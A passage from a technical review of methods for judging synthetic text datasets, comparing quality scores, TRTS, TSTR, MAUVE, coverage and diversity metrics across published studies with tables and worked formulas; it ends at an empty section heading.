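The result didn't extend to two-class tasks, where the maps for all three sources looked alike. On one of these tasks, product-review sentiment, Llama 2's reviews had also scored slightly below the baseline, so neither measure gave any sign that they were too plain. This is a reason for caution about film reviews, which are also a two-class sentiment task.

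A data map also measures something slightly different from TRTS, because its classifier trains on the same set it maps. If a synthetic set contains a hundred near-copies of one odd sentence, the classifier will learn that sentence quickly and the map will place all the copies in the easy region. A classifier trained on real reviews might misclassify the same sentence. Many examples in the easy region can therefore be a sign of repetition as well as of plain examples.

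The same goes for training speed. In training curves for ten tasks, Li and colleagues found that classifiers converged faster on synthetic text than on real text and were more prone to overfitting, or learning details that don't carry over to new examples. They attributed this to a lack of diversity, but it would also be expected if the examples were plain, and the curves can't separate the two explanations.

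In a more recent study, *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) removed much of the repetition before making their maps. They generated data with six open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and discarded texts that were too similar to one another or to the human-written set. So much text failed this filter that they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much as they needed. They then compared the synthetic and human sets by how often a classifier got each example right during training.

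Most of the generators produced examples that were easier than the human ones on two tasks: rating the sentiment of sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, and identifying the emotions in tweets. Because of the filter, copying can't explain much of this difference. The size of the difference varied. The map for the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, looked much like the human one on sentiment, with easy, ambiguous and hard regions, but the model produced no hard examples on emotions.

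Synthetic data can also be harder than real data. In dependency parsing, the task of working out how the words in a sentence relate grammatically, the synthetic examples were much harder to learn. The generators had to write the grammatical analysis as well as the sentence, and they did it badly; about 28% of cases needed structural repairs. Synthetic data seems to be too simple only when the generator can do the task well, because otherwise its mistakes make the data harder.

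Lago and colleagues also tested whether a prompt can ask for difficulty. They compared four prompts:

1. Basic instructions.
2. The same instructions with two human-written examples.
3. Instructions with two easy, two ambiguous and two hard examples.
4. The same six examples, with an explicit request for ambiguous text.

The prompts had no consistent effect on how easy the results were to learn. Larger models might respond better, since the largest one tested here was far smaller than today's leading models. However, Divekar and Durrett changed how easy the examples were to learn by giving Llama 2 a different product to write about each time, without asking for difficulty, so new material may have more effect than asking a model to be subtle.

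### Valid questions that are easier to answer

The most careful comparison of human and generated text comes from reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo recreate two human-written tests. DROP requires reasoning about quantities, and CondaQA is about negation. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. In an edited version, the guitar burns too, which changes the answer.

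The researchers revised their prompts several times to get usable questions. In the final version, GPT-4-Turbo wrote eight candidate questions for each passage, and the researchers used further language model calls to select the first that passed a series of checks. One researcher then read a sample and judged that 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions followed the original guidelines.

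Gill and colleagues also asked 16 language-processing researchers whether generated or human questions better met the guidelines. They chose the generated questions slightly more often, by 35.5% to 32.3% for CondaQA and 25.0% to 18.8% for DROP, and the rest were ties. On this evidence, the generated questions were at least as good as the human ones.

The generated questions were also easier. Gill and colleagues gave both versions to five language models, using only generated questions that the researcher had judged valid. DROP scoring gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

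| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

Every model did better on the generated questions, by an average of 21 points on DROP and 7 on CondaQA. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions, so it might have had an advantage in answering them, but models from other companies also scored higher on them.

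The design rules out some other explanations. Both versions used the same passages, so a narrower range of topics can't be the cause. Gill and colleagues also checked that the generated questions weren't paraphrases of the human ones. Cleaner labels are harder to rule out. Three people answered each generated question, and the researchers kept only those on which at least two agreed. They describe this filter only for the generated questions, so it may have removed some difficult cases from that set alone, though this is unlikely to explain all of the 21-point gap.

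Gill and colleagues think the human writers were more creative and interpreted the guidelines more loosely, which made their questions harder. They also wonder whether their own prompts, which broke the task into small steps with a check on each, made the questions more valid but less difficult. That seems plausible, because a question that passes every check is likely to be straightforward, just as a review that passes a check for positive sentiment is likely to be obviously positive.

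One result was an exception to the pattern. CondaQA also groups each question with four versions of its passage, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for all four. On these groups, Llama 3.3 70B scored 51.2% with human text and 36.4% with generated text, dropping from first among the five models to last. But based on the percentages, each version seems to have only about 44 groups, so each score has a margin of error of around 15 points.

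An easier test can still rank models correctly. When Majurski and Matuszek pooled multiple-choice questions from five generators, the resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from human questions. For open-ended questions, the correlation was only 0.61. Their models ranged from a small Llama with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and easy questions are enough to distinguish those two. Gill and colleagues compared models much closer in ability, where the missing hard questions matter more.

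Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their injury images. Classifiers trained on real images had 11% to 45% higher recall on hand-picked synthetic images than on matched real ones.

### A matching score can hide two errors

Plain examples raise a TRTS score and wrong labels lower it, so a dataset with both problems can end up level with the baseline. Suppose 80% of real film reviews are easy, and the classifier gets 97% of them right. The other 20% are hard, and it gets 65% of those right. The real baseline is then

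0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.906

or 90.6%. A synthetic set containing only easy reviews, all with correct labels, would score 97%. Now suppose that a share w of its labels are wrong. The earlier formula for wrong labels then gives

TRTS = 0.97 − w · (2 × 0.97 − 1) = 0.97 − 0.94w

If w is 6.8%, the score is 90.6%, the same as the baseline, even though the synthetic set has no hard reviews and has 136 wrong labels in every 2,000.

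A score above the baseline can also hide wrong labels. If the same set scored 94%, an evaluator might worry only that the text is too simple and miss the 3.2% of labels that are wrong.

Reading the reviews on which the classifier and the label disagree would expose the problem. A set of 2,000 real reviews would have 188 disagreements, 140 of them on hard reviews. The synthetic set would also have 188, but in about 132 of them the review would be easy and the classifier would be right. Someone who read even 20 of the synthetic disagreements would find many obvious raves labelled "negative".

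## Both scores in one experiment on private synthetic text

Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured quality, TRTS, TSTR and MAUVE on the same synthetic texts, so their results show how quality and TRTS compare with direct measures of utility (TSTR) and fidelity (MAUVE). They first asked the instruction-tuned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B to write IMDb film reviews, with no real reviews to imitate, and compared the results with real ones.

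The instruction-tuned model's reviews scored higher than real ones on both quality and TRTS, despite their repetitive openings. Banayeeanzade and colleagues took the near-perfect TRTS score as a sign that the reviews had too little nuance.

Sample reviews from a later experiment on Yelp business reviews show the difference between the two versions. The instruction-tuned model's review of a garage opens with a warning in capitals, lists grievances, and ends with a wish for a zero-star rating. The base model's review of a restaurant complains about a greasy $27 steak, suggests some discounts, and then calls the place "a great spot". A classifier would have no trouble labeling the garage review correctly but could easily mislabel the restaurant review.

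### Six private generators

The main experiment adds differential privacy, with a number called ε setting the strength of the guarantee. Replacing one private text with another can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance, so a smaller ε means stricter privacy. The results below are for ε = 5. Results for ε = 3 were similar for most methods.

All six methods use Llama 3.1 8B, but they use the private texts differently:

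- AUG-PE, the prompting method described earlier, comes from Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*. For privacy, it adds noise when it counts how many private texts lie closest to each candidate.
- Private prediction (PP) runs many prompts in parallel, each containing a private text, and combines their predictions of the next word. It pays a privacy cost for every token (a word or part of a word), as *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) explains, so long texts use up the budget.
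- PP++, from *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025), improves on PP by grouping similar private texts together.
- InvisibleInk, from Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, also combines predictions, but it limits only what each private text adds to the model's ordinary prediction. This lets it work with 8 private texts at a time, where PP used 200.
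- EPSVec, Banayeeanzade and colleagues' own method, finds the average difference between the model's internal activity on private texts and on its own texts. It adds noise to this average once, then uses it to steer the model as it writes, so longer texts cost no extra privacy.
- EPSVec++ is the same method with a base model.

PP++ also uses a base model here, and the other four methods use the instruction-tuned version.

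Each method was supposed to produce 2,000 texts, split evenly between the classes, for each of four corpora. Two are collections of positive and negative reviews, from IMDb and Yelp. The third consists of biology abstracts from the site BioRxiv, in four fields. The fourth consists of peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, which recommend either acceptance or rejection. BERT was the classifier for both TRTS and TSTR. The results for film reviews were as follows, with every column except quality in percent:

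| Source of the reviews | Quality (1 to 10) | TRTS | TSTR | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 6.7 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 89.3 |
| InvisibleInk | 9.3 | 99.5 | 78.7 | 0.4 |
| AUG-PE | 8.1 | 97.4 | 73.1 | 0.5 |
| PP | 7.3 | 93.9 | 57.4 | 3.1 |
| EPSVec++ | 6.2 | 86.9 | 84.3 | 72.3 |
| EPSVec | 5.2 | 96.2 | 86.9 | 8.4 |
| PP++ | 4.5 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 14.9 |
| Two real examples, no privacy | 5.6 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 61.3 |

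Reviews generated by InvisibleInk, AUG-PE and PP all scored higher than real reviews on both quality and TRTS (train on real, test on synthetic). Yet training on these synthetic reviews instead of real ones lowered accuracy on real reviews by 12 to 33 points, and their MAUVE scores were close to zero.

The pattern holds beyond film reviews. Six methods applied to four corpora gave 24 synthetic datasets, and eight of these beat real text on both scores that take little compute: InvisibleInk's on all four corpora, and AUG-PE's and PP's on IMDb and Yelp. None of the 24 matched real text on TSTR or MAUVE. Those eight had MAUVE scores below 9, and their TSTR scores were 2.6 to 33.3 points below the real baseline.

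The last row of the table shows the opposite error. Here the base model was given two real examples in its prompt, with no privacy protection. Its texts scored below real text on both quality and TRTS on all four corpora, but their TSTR scores were 0.2 to 2.3 points higher than those of all six private methods on every corpus. Requiring quality and TRTS scores at least as high as those of real text would have excluded the most useful synthetic data in the study.

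### Three misleading results

Three datasets from the other corpora show how the scores can go wrong in different ways.

| Source of the texts | Quality (1 to 10) | TRTS | TSTR | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews, real | 7.1 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 95.8 |
| ICLR reviews, InvisibleInk | 9.1 | 97.9 | 61.7 | 0.5 |
| ICLR reviews, AUG-PE | 7.8 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 0.4 |
| Yelp reviews, real | 6.4 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 95.9 |
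| Yelp reviews, PP++ | 4.9 | 83.4 | 91.3 | 69.8 |

InvisibleInk's ICLR reviews do extremely well on both scores, and their TRTS score is almost 25 points above the baseline. Real peer reviews are hard to classify because reviewers often praise papers they reject and criticise papers they accept. InvisibleInk's reviews apparently make the verdict clear, so they give a classifier few ambiguous cases to learn from. Guessing would be about 50% accurate. Training on real reviews raises accuracy 23 points above that, and training on InvisibleInk's reviews raises it about 12 points.

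The way InvisibleInk works may explain the high scores. When the budget for privacy or computing is small, it can take very little from the private texts, and its output approaches what the model would have written without them. Vinod and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the text stays fluent where other methods produce gibberish. But with an instruction-tuned model, it could mean 2,000 polished peer reviews that owe little to the real ones. (In their own experiments, InvisibleInk's MAUVE scores for hospital notes were around 70, but they used a different model and a more lenient MAUVE setting.)

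PP++'s Yelp reviews have the lowest quality and TRTS scores of the six methods on that corpus, but the highest TSTR and MAUVE scores. Training on them instead of real reviews lowers the score by only 2.3 points. One sample calls the food "okay....nothing special", says the fries were drenched in oil, praises the server and the board games, and stops in the middle of a sentence. A low quality score for this review is justified, and a classifier could reasonably get it wrong, but it is also much like what people write on Yelp.

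The TRTS score of 83.4% is 10.3 points below the baseline. By the earlier formula for a two-class task, wrong labels on about 12% of the reviews could explain the whole gap. Mixed or unfinished reviews could also explain some of it. In either case, most of the labels were good enough for BERT to learn from.

Vinod and colleagues warn that poor text can get a high TSTR score if it contains the right keywords. They trained a classifier on another method's Yelp reviews, which averaged no more than 30 tokens, and it still identified the type of business 57% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Keywords probably don't fully explain PP++'s TSTR score, though, because its MAUVE score is also high.

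AUG-PE's ICLR reviews got a higher quality score from the judge model than real reviews did, but their labels carry no information. The TRTS score (50.7%) and the TSTR score are both about what random guessing would give. TRTS detects this problem because it tests the labels, which the judge model was not given.

The instruction-tuned model could write reviews with a clear verdict, since it did so for InvisibleInk. The most likely explanation is a fault in the set-up, such as a prompt that left out the label or a step that mixed the labels up. AUG-PE can produce reviews that reflect their labels. When Xie and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5 at ε = 1, a classifier trained on its ICLR reviews predicted real reviewers' ratings with 43.1% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for one trained on the same number of real reviews. With the much weaker GPT-2 as the generator, accuracy was 32.0%, the same as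 always choosing the most common rating.

### Rank correlations across the six methods

People often use cheap scores to choose between datasets, and for this only the order matters. With n methods and no ties, the Spearman correlation between two rankings is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between method i's two ranks. For the film reviews, the ranks are:

| Method | Rank by quality | Rank by TSTR | d² |
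|---|---|---|---|
| InvisibleInk | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| AUG-PE | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| PP | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| EPSVec++ | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| EPSVec | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| PP++ | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/210 = 0.09, which is close to no relationship at all. The same calculation for the other measures and corpora gives these correlations:

| Corpus | Quality and TSTR | TRTS and TSTR | Quality and MAUVE | TRTS and MAUVE | MAUVE and TSTR |
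|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.09 | 0.37 | −0.83 | −0.89 | 0.09 |
| Yelp | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.81 | −0.77 | 0.37 |
| BioRxiv | 0.31 | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| ICLR | 0.09 | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

Quality is a poor predictor of which dataset is best for training. On three of the four corpora, it has a strong negative correlation with MAUVE, so the better-written datasets tended to be less like the real text. TRTS predicts TSTR somewhat better than quality does, especially on the abstracts and the peer reviews.

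Six methods are too few to prove any of this. The correlation of 0.09 between quality and TSTR on IMDb is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. If quality and MAUVE were unrelated, a correlation as strong as −0.83, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Only the −0.89 passes the usual 5% threshold, and we would expect one correlation in a table of 20 to pass by chance. The four corpora also aren't independent tests, since they all involve the same six methods.

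The negative correlations with MAUVE may also largely reflect which of the six methods use a base model. On both IMDb and Yelp, the two methods that do so got the two highest MAUVE scores. Base models write less polished and more varied text.

Even with a correlation near zero, choosing the method with the highest quality score would have given a TSTR score above the average of the six methods on every corpus. That method was InvisibleInk on all four corpora. Its TSTR score was 8.2 points below the best method's on IMDb, 5.9 below on ICLR, 2.8 below on Yelp and 0.1 below on BioRxiv. The average is low partly because some of the methods failed badly.

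### In-context tests on the same texts

On the film reviews, the in-context version of TRTS ranked the six methods in the same order as BERT did, so the high scores of methods such as InvisibleInk are not specific to one classifier.

In-context TSTR was much less informative. The language model classified between 93.3% and 94.3% of real reviews correctly when its examples were synthetic film reviews, depending on the method, and 93.2% when they were real reviews. BERT's accuracy on the same six datasets ranged from 54.2% to 86.9%.

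As with the biology abstracts, the language model was probably relying on its earlier training. On the peer reviews, it did slightly better with AUG-PE's randomly labelled examples in the prompt than with real examples (74.2% against 72.0%). Because meaningless labels did as well as real ones, this test can't measure how useful a dataset is for training.

### Other explanations for the results

PP and PP++ couldn't produce the full 2,000 texts for IMDb, BioRxiv or ICLR because those datasets were too small. Both methods need large batches of private texts, and a small corpus yields few of them. In batches of 200, Yelp's 560,000 reviews make 2,800 batches, while IMDb's 25,000 make 125 and ICLR's 11,000 make 55. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* treats about 2,000 texts as the minimum for computing MAUVE or training BERT.

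The shortage probably explains the oddest result in the study. PP's biology abstracts had a TRTS score of 96.8%, 5 points above the baseline, but a classifier trained on them labeled only 26.9% of real abstracts correctly, when guessing would get 25%. PP's abstracts matched their labels, but there were apparently too few to train on. Neither TRTS nor a quality score depends on the size of the dataset, so neither can reveal this problem.

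Leaving out PP and PP++ lowers the correlation between quality and TSTR from 0.09 to −0.8 on both IMDb and ICLR, and from 0.31 to −0.2 on BioRxiv. The new figures rest on only four methods, so they are no more reliable than the originals, but they show how sensitive the correlation is to which methods are included.

The texts from PP and PP++ were also short, and the printed samples from both methods break off mid-sentence. This could lower their quality scores, since an unfinished review is less coherent. But it can't be the main reason for PP++'s low score, because PP's Yelp reviews also break off and still averaged 8.0.

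The methods also ran at different temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is. EPSVec used 1.6, AUG-PE used 1.2, and PP and InvisibleInk used 1.0. A higher temperature tends to make text more varied and less polished, so it could move quality and MAUVE in opposite directions regardless of the privacy method.

EPSVec's texts also went through the judge-model filter described earlier, which should raise their quality scores. The effect seems to have been small, since its film reviews averaged only 5.2 even though the filter was meant to remove anything below 6. Either the judge model behind the published scores gave lower scores than the filter did, or this version of the method ran without the filter.

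Some of the private texts may have been in Llama's training data. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested private generators on nine medical, financial and legal corpora. MAUVE scores were higher for corpora that overlapped more with public web text, with a correlation of 0.76. The IMDb and Yelp reviews have been public for years, so overlap could have raised their MAUVE scores too. But overlap can't explain all the differences in MAUVE scores. EPSVec++ scored 62.2 on the BioRxiv corpus, which contains only papers from after Llama's training data ends, and 33.0 on the ICLR reviews, which were already public when that data was collected.

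Sun and colleagues also give a reason not to generalise from EPSVec's results. They ran EPSVec with a much smaller Llama model (1 billion parameters), and its MAUVE score never exceeded 0.08 out of 1, even without privacy noise. Its texts were the most useful for training on one medical corpus, but on a legal corpus, classifiers trained on them did worse than always choosing the most common class.

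The two direct measures can also disagree. On IMDb, EPSVec scored much lower than EPSVec++ on MAUVE (8.4 against 72.3) but slightly higher on TSTR (86.9% against 84.3%). On BioRxiv, InvisibleInk's abstracts had a MAUVE score of 0.9 and EPSVec++'s had 62.2, but the two sets were about equally useful for training. Sun and colleagues found a similar case with EU legal documents. Without privacy noise, a diffusion model, which writes by gradually turning random noise into text, produced the most useful training data. But the people, places and organisations named in its texts resembled those in the real documents much less than a rival method's did.

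## How well the two scores predict usefulness for training

A higher quality score or TRTS score doesn't necessarily mean that the synthetic texts will train a better model. Both scores are averages over the synthetic texts, but the accuracy of a classifier trained on them also depends on which kinds of real text the generator failed to produce.

Suppose a fifth of real film reviews are of kinds that a synthetic set leaves out, such as sarcasm and grudging praise. A classifier trained on this set gets 8% of the other reviews wrong. Its overall error on real reviews is then

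0.80 × 8% + 0.20 × (error on the missing kinds)

If the classifier gets 10% of reviews of the missing kinds wrong, its overall error is 8.4%. If it does no better than chance on them, its overall error is 16.4%. The quality and TRTS scores are the same in both cases, because no synthetic review belongs to the missing kinds.

### What theory guarantees

Domain adaptation is the study of training a model on one kind of data and using it on another. Its best-known result, which Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, trace to a 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues, limits how badly such a model can do. For a classifier trained on synthetic text, it is

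error on real text ≤ error on synthetic text + distance + constant

The distance is based on how often two classifiers of the chosen type, such as two versions of BERT, disagree with each other. It is the largest difference that any pair can have between its disagreement rate on synthetic reviews and its rate on real ones. If two classifiers agree about every synthetic review but disagree about 20% of real ones, the distance is at least 20 percentage points. Both fit the synthetic reviews equally well, so training on those reviews could produce the one that does worse on real reviews.

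The constant is the lowest total error that any single classifier of that type can achieve on the synthetic and real text together. It is small when the labels mean the same thing in both datasets.

Writing quality doesn't appear in the bound. TRTS does help with the constant, because the classifier trained on real text is one candidate for the best single classifier:

constant ≤ (1 − TRTR) + (1 − TRTS)

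For InvisibleInk's film reviews, using the results from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, that sum is 9.3% + 0.5%, or 9.8%. A classifier trained on those reviews got 21.3% of real ones wrong. The other 11.5 points must come from the distance and from errors on synthetic text. Such plain reviews are easy to learn, so most of the 11.5 points probably comes from the distance. The near-perfect TRTS score was good evidence that the labels were right, but it didn't measure the distance.

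Odunlami and colleagues look more closely at what happens when synthetic data misses part of the real distribution. They assume two classes and labels that mean the same thing in both datasets. If the synthetic data covers everything in the real data, what a classifier learns from it also applies to the real data. For example, suppose no kind of review is more than ten times as common on IMDb as in the synthetic set. Then a classifier's rate of avoidable errors on real reviews is at most ten times its rate on synthetic ones, and training on more synthetic data lowers both rates.

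That guarantee fails if some kinds of real text are missing. Even with unlimited synthetic data, a flexible enough classifier could be right about every synthetic text and wrong about every text of the missing kinds. This can happen even when the usual measures of distance between the real and synthetic distributions are very small. A guarantee is possible again only if labels and predictions can't change abruptly between similar texts. The extra error is then at most the share of real texts that are too far from every correctly classified synthetic text.

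To see whether the worst case can happen in practice, Odunlami and colleagues had four image generators recreate photographs of eight kinds of big cat and bear. They trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. It got at most 0.5% of synthetic images wrong and 99.25% of real ones.

Among 90 ordinary models trained on synthetic images alone, those with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones, with an r² of up to 0.92. This result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing many models trained on one generator's images. Someone choosing between synthetic datasets has one model and many datasets, and the result doesn't show that a score that takes little compute can identify the best dataset for training.

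### Scores for individual texts

The best evidence on judge models comes from *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024). In that study, six language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, generated training data for maths, coding and following instructions. In each subject, the models wrote new problems, answered existing ones, and improved existing pairs of questions and answers. Each model produced 10,000 examples for each of the nine combinations of subject and task.

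Kim and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and compared the result with Meta's own instruction-tuned version:

gap recovered = (trained model − base model) / (Meta's version − base model) × 100%

A value of 50% means that training on the synthetic data produced half the improvement that Meta achieved, and a negative value means that it made the model worse.

Two judge models rated every answer from 1 to 5 for quality and every question from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Kim and colleagues also measured diversity, perplexity, another automatic quality score, and the generator's ability to solve problems. They condensed all of these measures into five summary numbers, which together accounted for 32.5% of the variation in the gap recovered.

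Even that figure is somewhat flattering. There were only 54 combinations of generator and setting, and five meaningless numbers would account for about 9% of the variation in 54 results by chance. It also describes all the measures together, so a quality score alone would probably predict less. (The paper states that the five summary numbers explain 93.4% of the variance in the results, which is inconsistent with 32.5%. The larger figure appears to be the share of variation in the original measures that the summary keeps.)

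Stronger generators didn't reliably produce better training data either. On new coding problems, data from the small Llama 3.1 8B recovered 55.7% of the gap, compared with 23.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.6% for Llama 3.1 405B. These models all date from 2024, but the result is a reason not to choose a generator by its general ability.

In *RoSE*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison for classifiers. They had six open language models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, generate data for classifying sentiment, topics, and requests to a virtual assistant. The data covered 11 languages, including English, Welsh and Telugu, giving 33 combinations of task and language. For each combination, they trained a small classifier ten times on each generator's texts and tested it on human-written text. They then checked which easily computed measures would have identified the best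 generator.

They tested two measures that resemble TRTS and a judge model's quality score, but neither score itself. The silhouette score is high when texts with the same label have similar embeddings and texts with different labels don't. Like TRTS, it is higher when the texts' labels are easy to recognise. The other is the share of texts that pass the generator's own check, which is a rough kind of judge filter.

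The table shows how many F1 points each way of choosing a generator loses on average, compared with always choosing the best one. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Rule for choosing a generator | Picked the best (of 33) | Loss, assistant requests | Loss, topic | Loss, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest silhouette score | 4 | 2.70 | 8.02 | 9.47 |
| Most texts passing the check | 7 | 3.26 | 4.82 | 6.02 |
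| Largest model | 12 | 1.73 | 0.31 | 5.52 |
| Random choice | 5 | 3.05 | 4.65 | 6.07 |
| RoSE | 20 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The check was about as good as choosing at random. On topic and sentiment, choosing the generator with the best-separated labels was clearly worse than random, as one would expect if well-separated labels often come from text that is too plain or repetitive. TRTS might do better because it uses a classifier trained on real text, but it can also give high scores to such text.

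Choosing the largest model worked fairly well only because the largest, Llama 3 70B, happened to be good at topics. When Cegin and colleagues left it out, choosing the largest remaining model did worse than choosing at random.

### Measures of coverage

RoSE, the method that Cegin and colleagues propose, does much better because it tests a trained classifier on texts its generator didn't write. For each generator g out of K candidates, it trains a classifier f on that generator's texts and tests it on the synthetic texts S from every other generator h:

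RoSE(g) = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ F1(f_g, S_h), summed over every h other than g

If one generator used the word "luminous" in every positive film review, its reviews could have excellent quality and TRTS scores. A classifier trained on them would do well on more reviews from the same generator but badly on reviews from the other five, so the RoSE score would be low.

RoSE scores had an average correlation of about 0.6 with accuracy on human-written text, and none of the other measures had a consistently positive correlation. The correlation between the rankings was weaker, so RoSE is better at finding a good generator than at ranking all six.

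The method requires training a classifier for every candidate, so it takes more computation than a quality score or TRTS. It also can't detect something that every generator leaves out. If all six models avoid grudging praise, a classifier that fails on grudging praise won't get a lower score.

A test without human examples in the prompts suggests that this second weakness matters. In the main experiment, each prompt included ten human-written texts, which probably made the synthetic test sets more like real text. Without them, three other measures worked better than RoSE for choosing generators. The synthetic text also became less useful, and classifiers trained on it lost 8.45 points on average.

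Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, measure coverage directly by comparing embeddings with those of a reference dataset. They compute three numbers:

- N is the average distance from each synthetic text to its nearest reference text.
- W is the average distance when the synthetic texts have to be shared out evenly among all the reference texts, in whichever way makes the total distance smallest.
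- κ is the average distance between two reference texts picked at random.

The two scores are then

fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

Suppose the reference dataset has one review each of a comedy, a drama, a horror film and a documentary, all 10 units apart. A synthetic set has four reviews, each 1 unit from the comedy review and about 10 from the others. N is 1 because every synthetic review is 1 unit from its nearest real review. W is (1 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4, or 7.75, because three of the synthetic reviews have to be matched with reviews of other genres. κ is 7.5 because a random pair sometimes contains the same review twice. Fidelity is therefore 0.88, and diversity is only 0.41.

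This version of fidelity is narrower than matching the whole distribution. Like a quality score or TRTS, it is an average over the synthetic texts, so it also can't show whether they leave out kinds of text found in the real data.

To test the measures, Wang and colleagues made seven synthetic versions of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite real problems and varied the number of originals it could start from, between 0.1% and 10% of the collection. All seven datasets were about the same size, so at 0.1% GPT-4.1 rewrote each original about a thousand times. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each dataset and tested it on real GSM8K problems.

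Across the seven datasets, diversity had a correlation of 0.973 with accuracy on the real problems. Fidelity had a correlation of −0.670, but with only seven datasets, that is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.95 to 0.17. A judge model scoring each problem alone would probably have rated the seven datasets much the same, because a rewritten problem can be clear and have a correct solution whether it is one of ten versions or one of a thousand.

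The correlation of 0.973 is so high partly because the experiment varied little besides diversity. The experiment shows that diversity can determine how useful the data is when quality is roughly constant. It doesn't show that diversity would predict accuracy as well among datasets from different generators.

Evidence from medicine is weaker but more realistic. Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026), in *Measuring the gap*, trained small models to find names, dates, addresses and contact details so that hospitals could remove them from patient notes. They trained the models on real and synthetic text, tested them on several other collections, and compared 24 measures of difference between the training and test text with the loss in F1.

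The best predictor was the difference in word frequencies between the two texts, with a correlation of 0.54. Differences in embeddings were almost as good, at about 0.5. Differences in style, such as punctuation and capital letters, had no consistent link with the loss.

Part of that correlation comes from comparing models tested on text from the same collection as their training text, where both the difference and the loss were small, with models tested on text from a different field. Telling those two situations apart is much easier than choosing between two plausible synthetic datasets.

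### Asking a judge model whether text looks real

A judge model might predict usefulness better with a different question. Chen and Zhong (2025), in *SYNQUE*, set out to rank synthetic datasets using only a small sample of real text without labels. Their judge-based score, LENS, measures whether a text looks real, not whether it is well written:

1. A reasoning model reads samples from the real and synthetic datasets and lists up to ten similarities and up to ten differences.
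2. A second model reads these lists and one synthetic text. It rates how likely the text is to be real, from 0 to 4, and separately how likely it is to be synthetic.
3. A program divides each rating by the average that real texts get for the same question.
4. It computes the "real" result as a share of the two results combined.
5. It repeats the scoring with a list of differences written from the other dataset's side, and averages everything.

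Suppose a synthetic tweet gets 2 for "real", where real tweets average 3, and 3 for "synthetic", where real tweets average 1.5. Dividing each rating by the real-tweet average gives 0.67 and 2, so the tweet's score is 0.67/(0.67 + 2) = 0.25. A typical real tweet would get 0.5.

These corrections address several biases in ordinary judge scores. For example, a model that rates everything highly also rates the real texts highly, so the division cancels out this bias.

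Chen and Zhong compared LENS with other measures on several tasks. For sentiment classification, they used four language models and eight prompts to make 32 synthetic sets of financial tweets, trained classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on 2,388 real tweets. They also tested models that turn questions into database queries and models that navigate websites. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and performance on real data. Its last column gives the average F1, on real tweets, of classifiers trained on the three datasets that each measure ranked highest.

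| Measure | Sentiment | Database queries | Web navigation | Sentiment F1, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 52.0 |
| MAUVE | 0.53 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 54.6 |
| How hard it is for a classifier to tell real from synthetic | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 55.3 |
| Diversity of the synthetic set | 0.68 | 0.48 | −0.11 | 54.2 |

The average for all 32 sets of tweets was 49.6, so LENS helped, but every other measure in the table helped more. A diversity measure that doesn't use real text had the best correlation for sentiment. With 32 datasets, the difference between 0.38 and 0.68 could be partly due to chance.

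One likely reason for the modest result is that LENS is still an average over separate texts, so it can't detect repetition.

LENS did best on web navigation, where each example is a long record of pages and actions that is hard to reduce to an embedding. But a correlation of 0.15 is too weak to help much in choosing a dataset.

Both scores predicted usefulness much better with a little more real text. For database queries, doubling the sample of real questions from 25 to 50 raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for LENS and from 0.23 to 0.67 for MAUVE.

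### Filtering with a judge model

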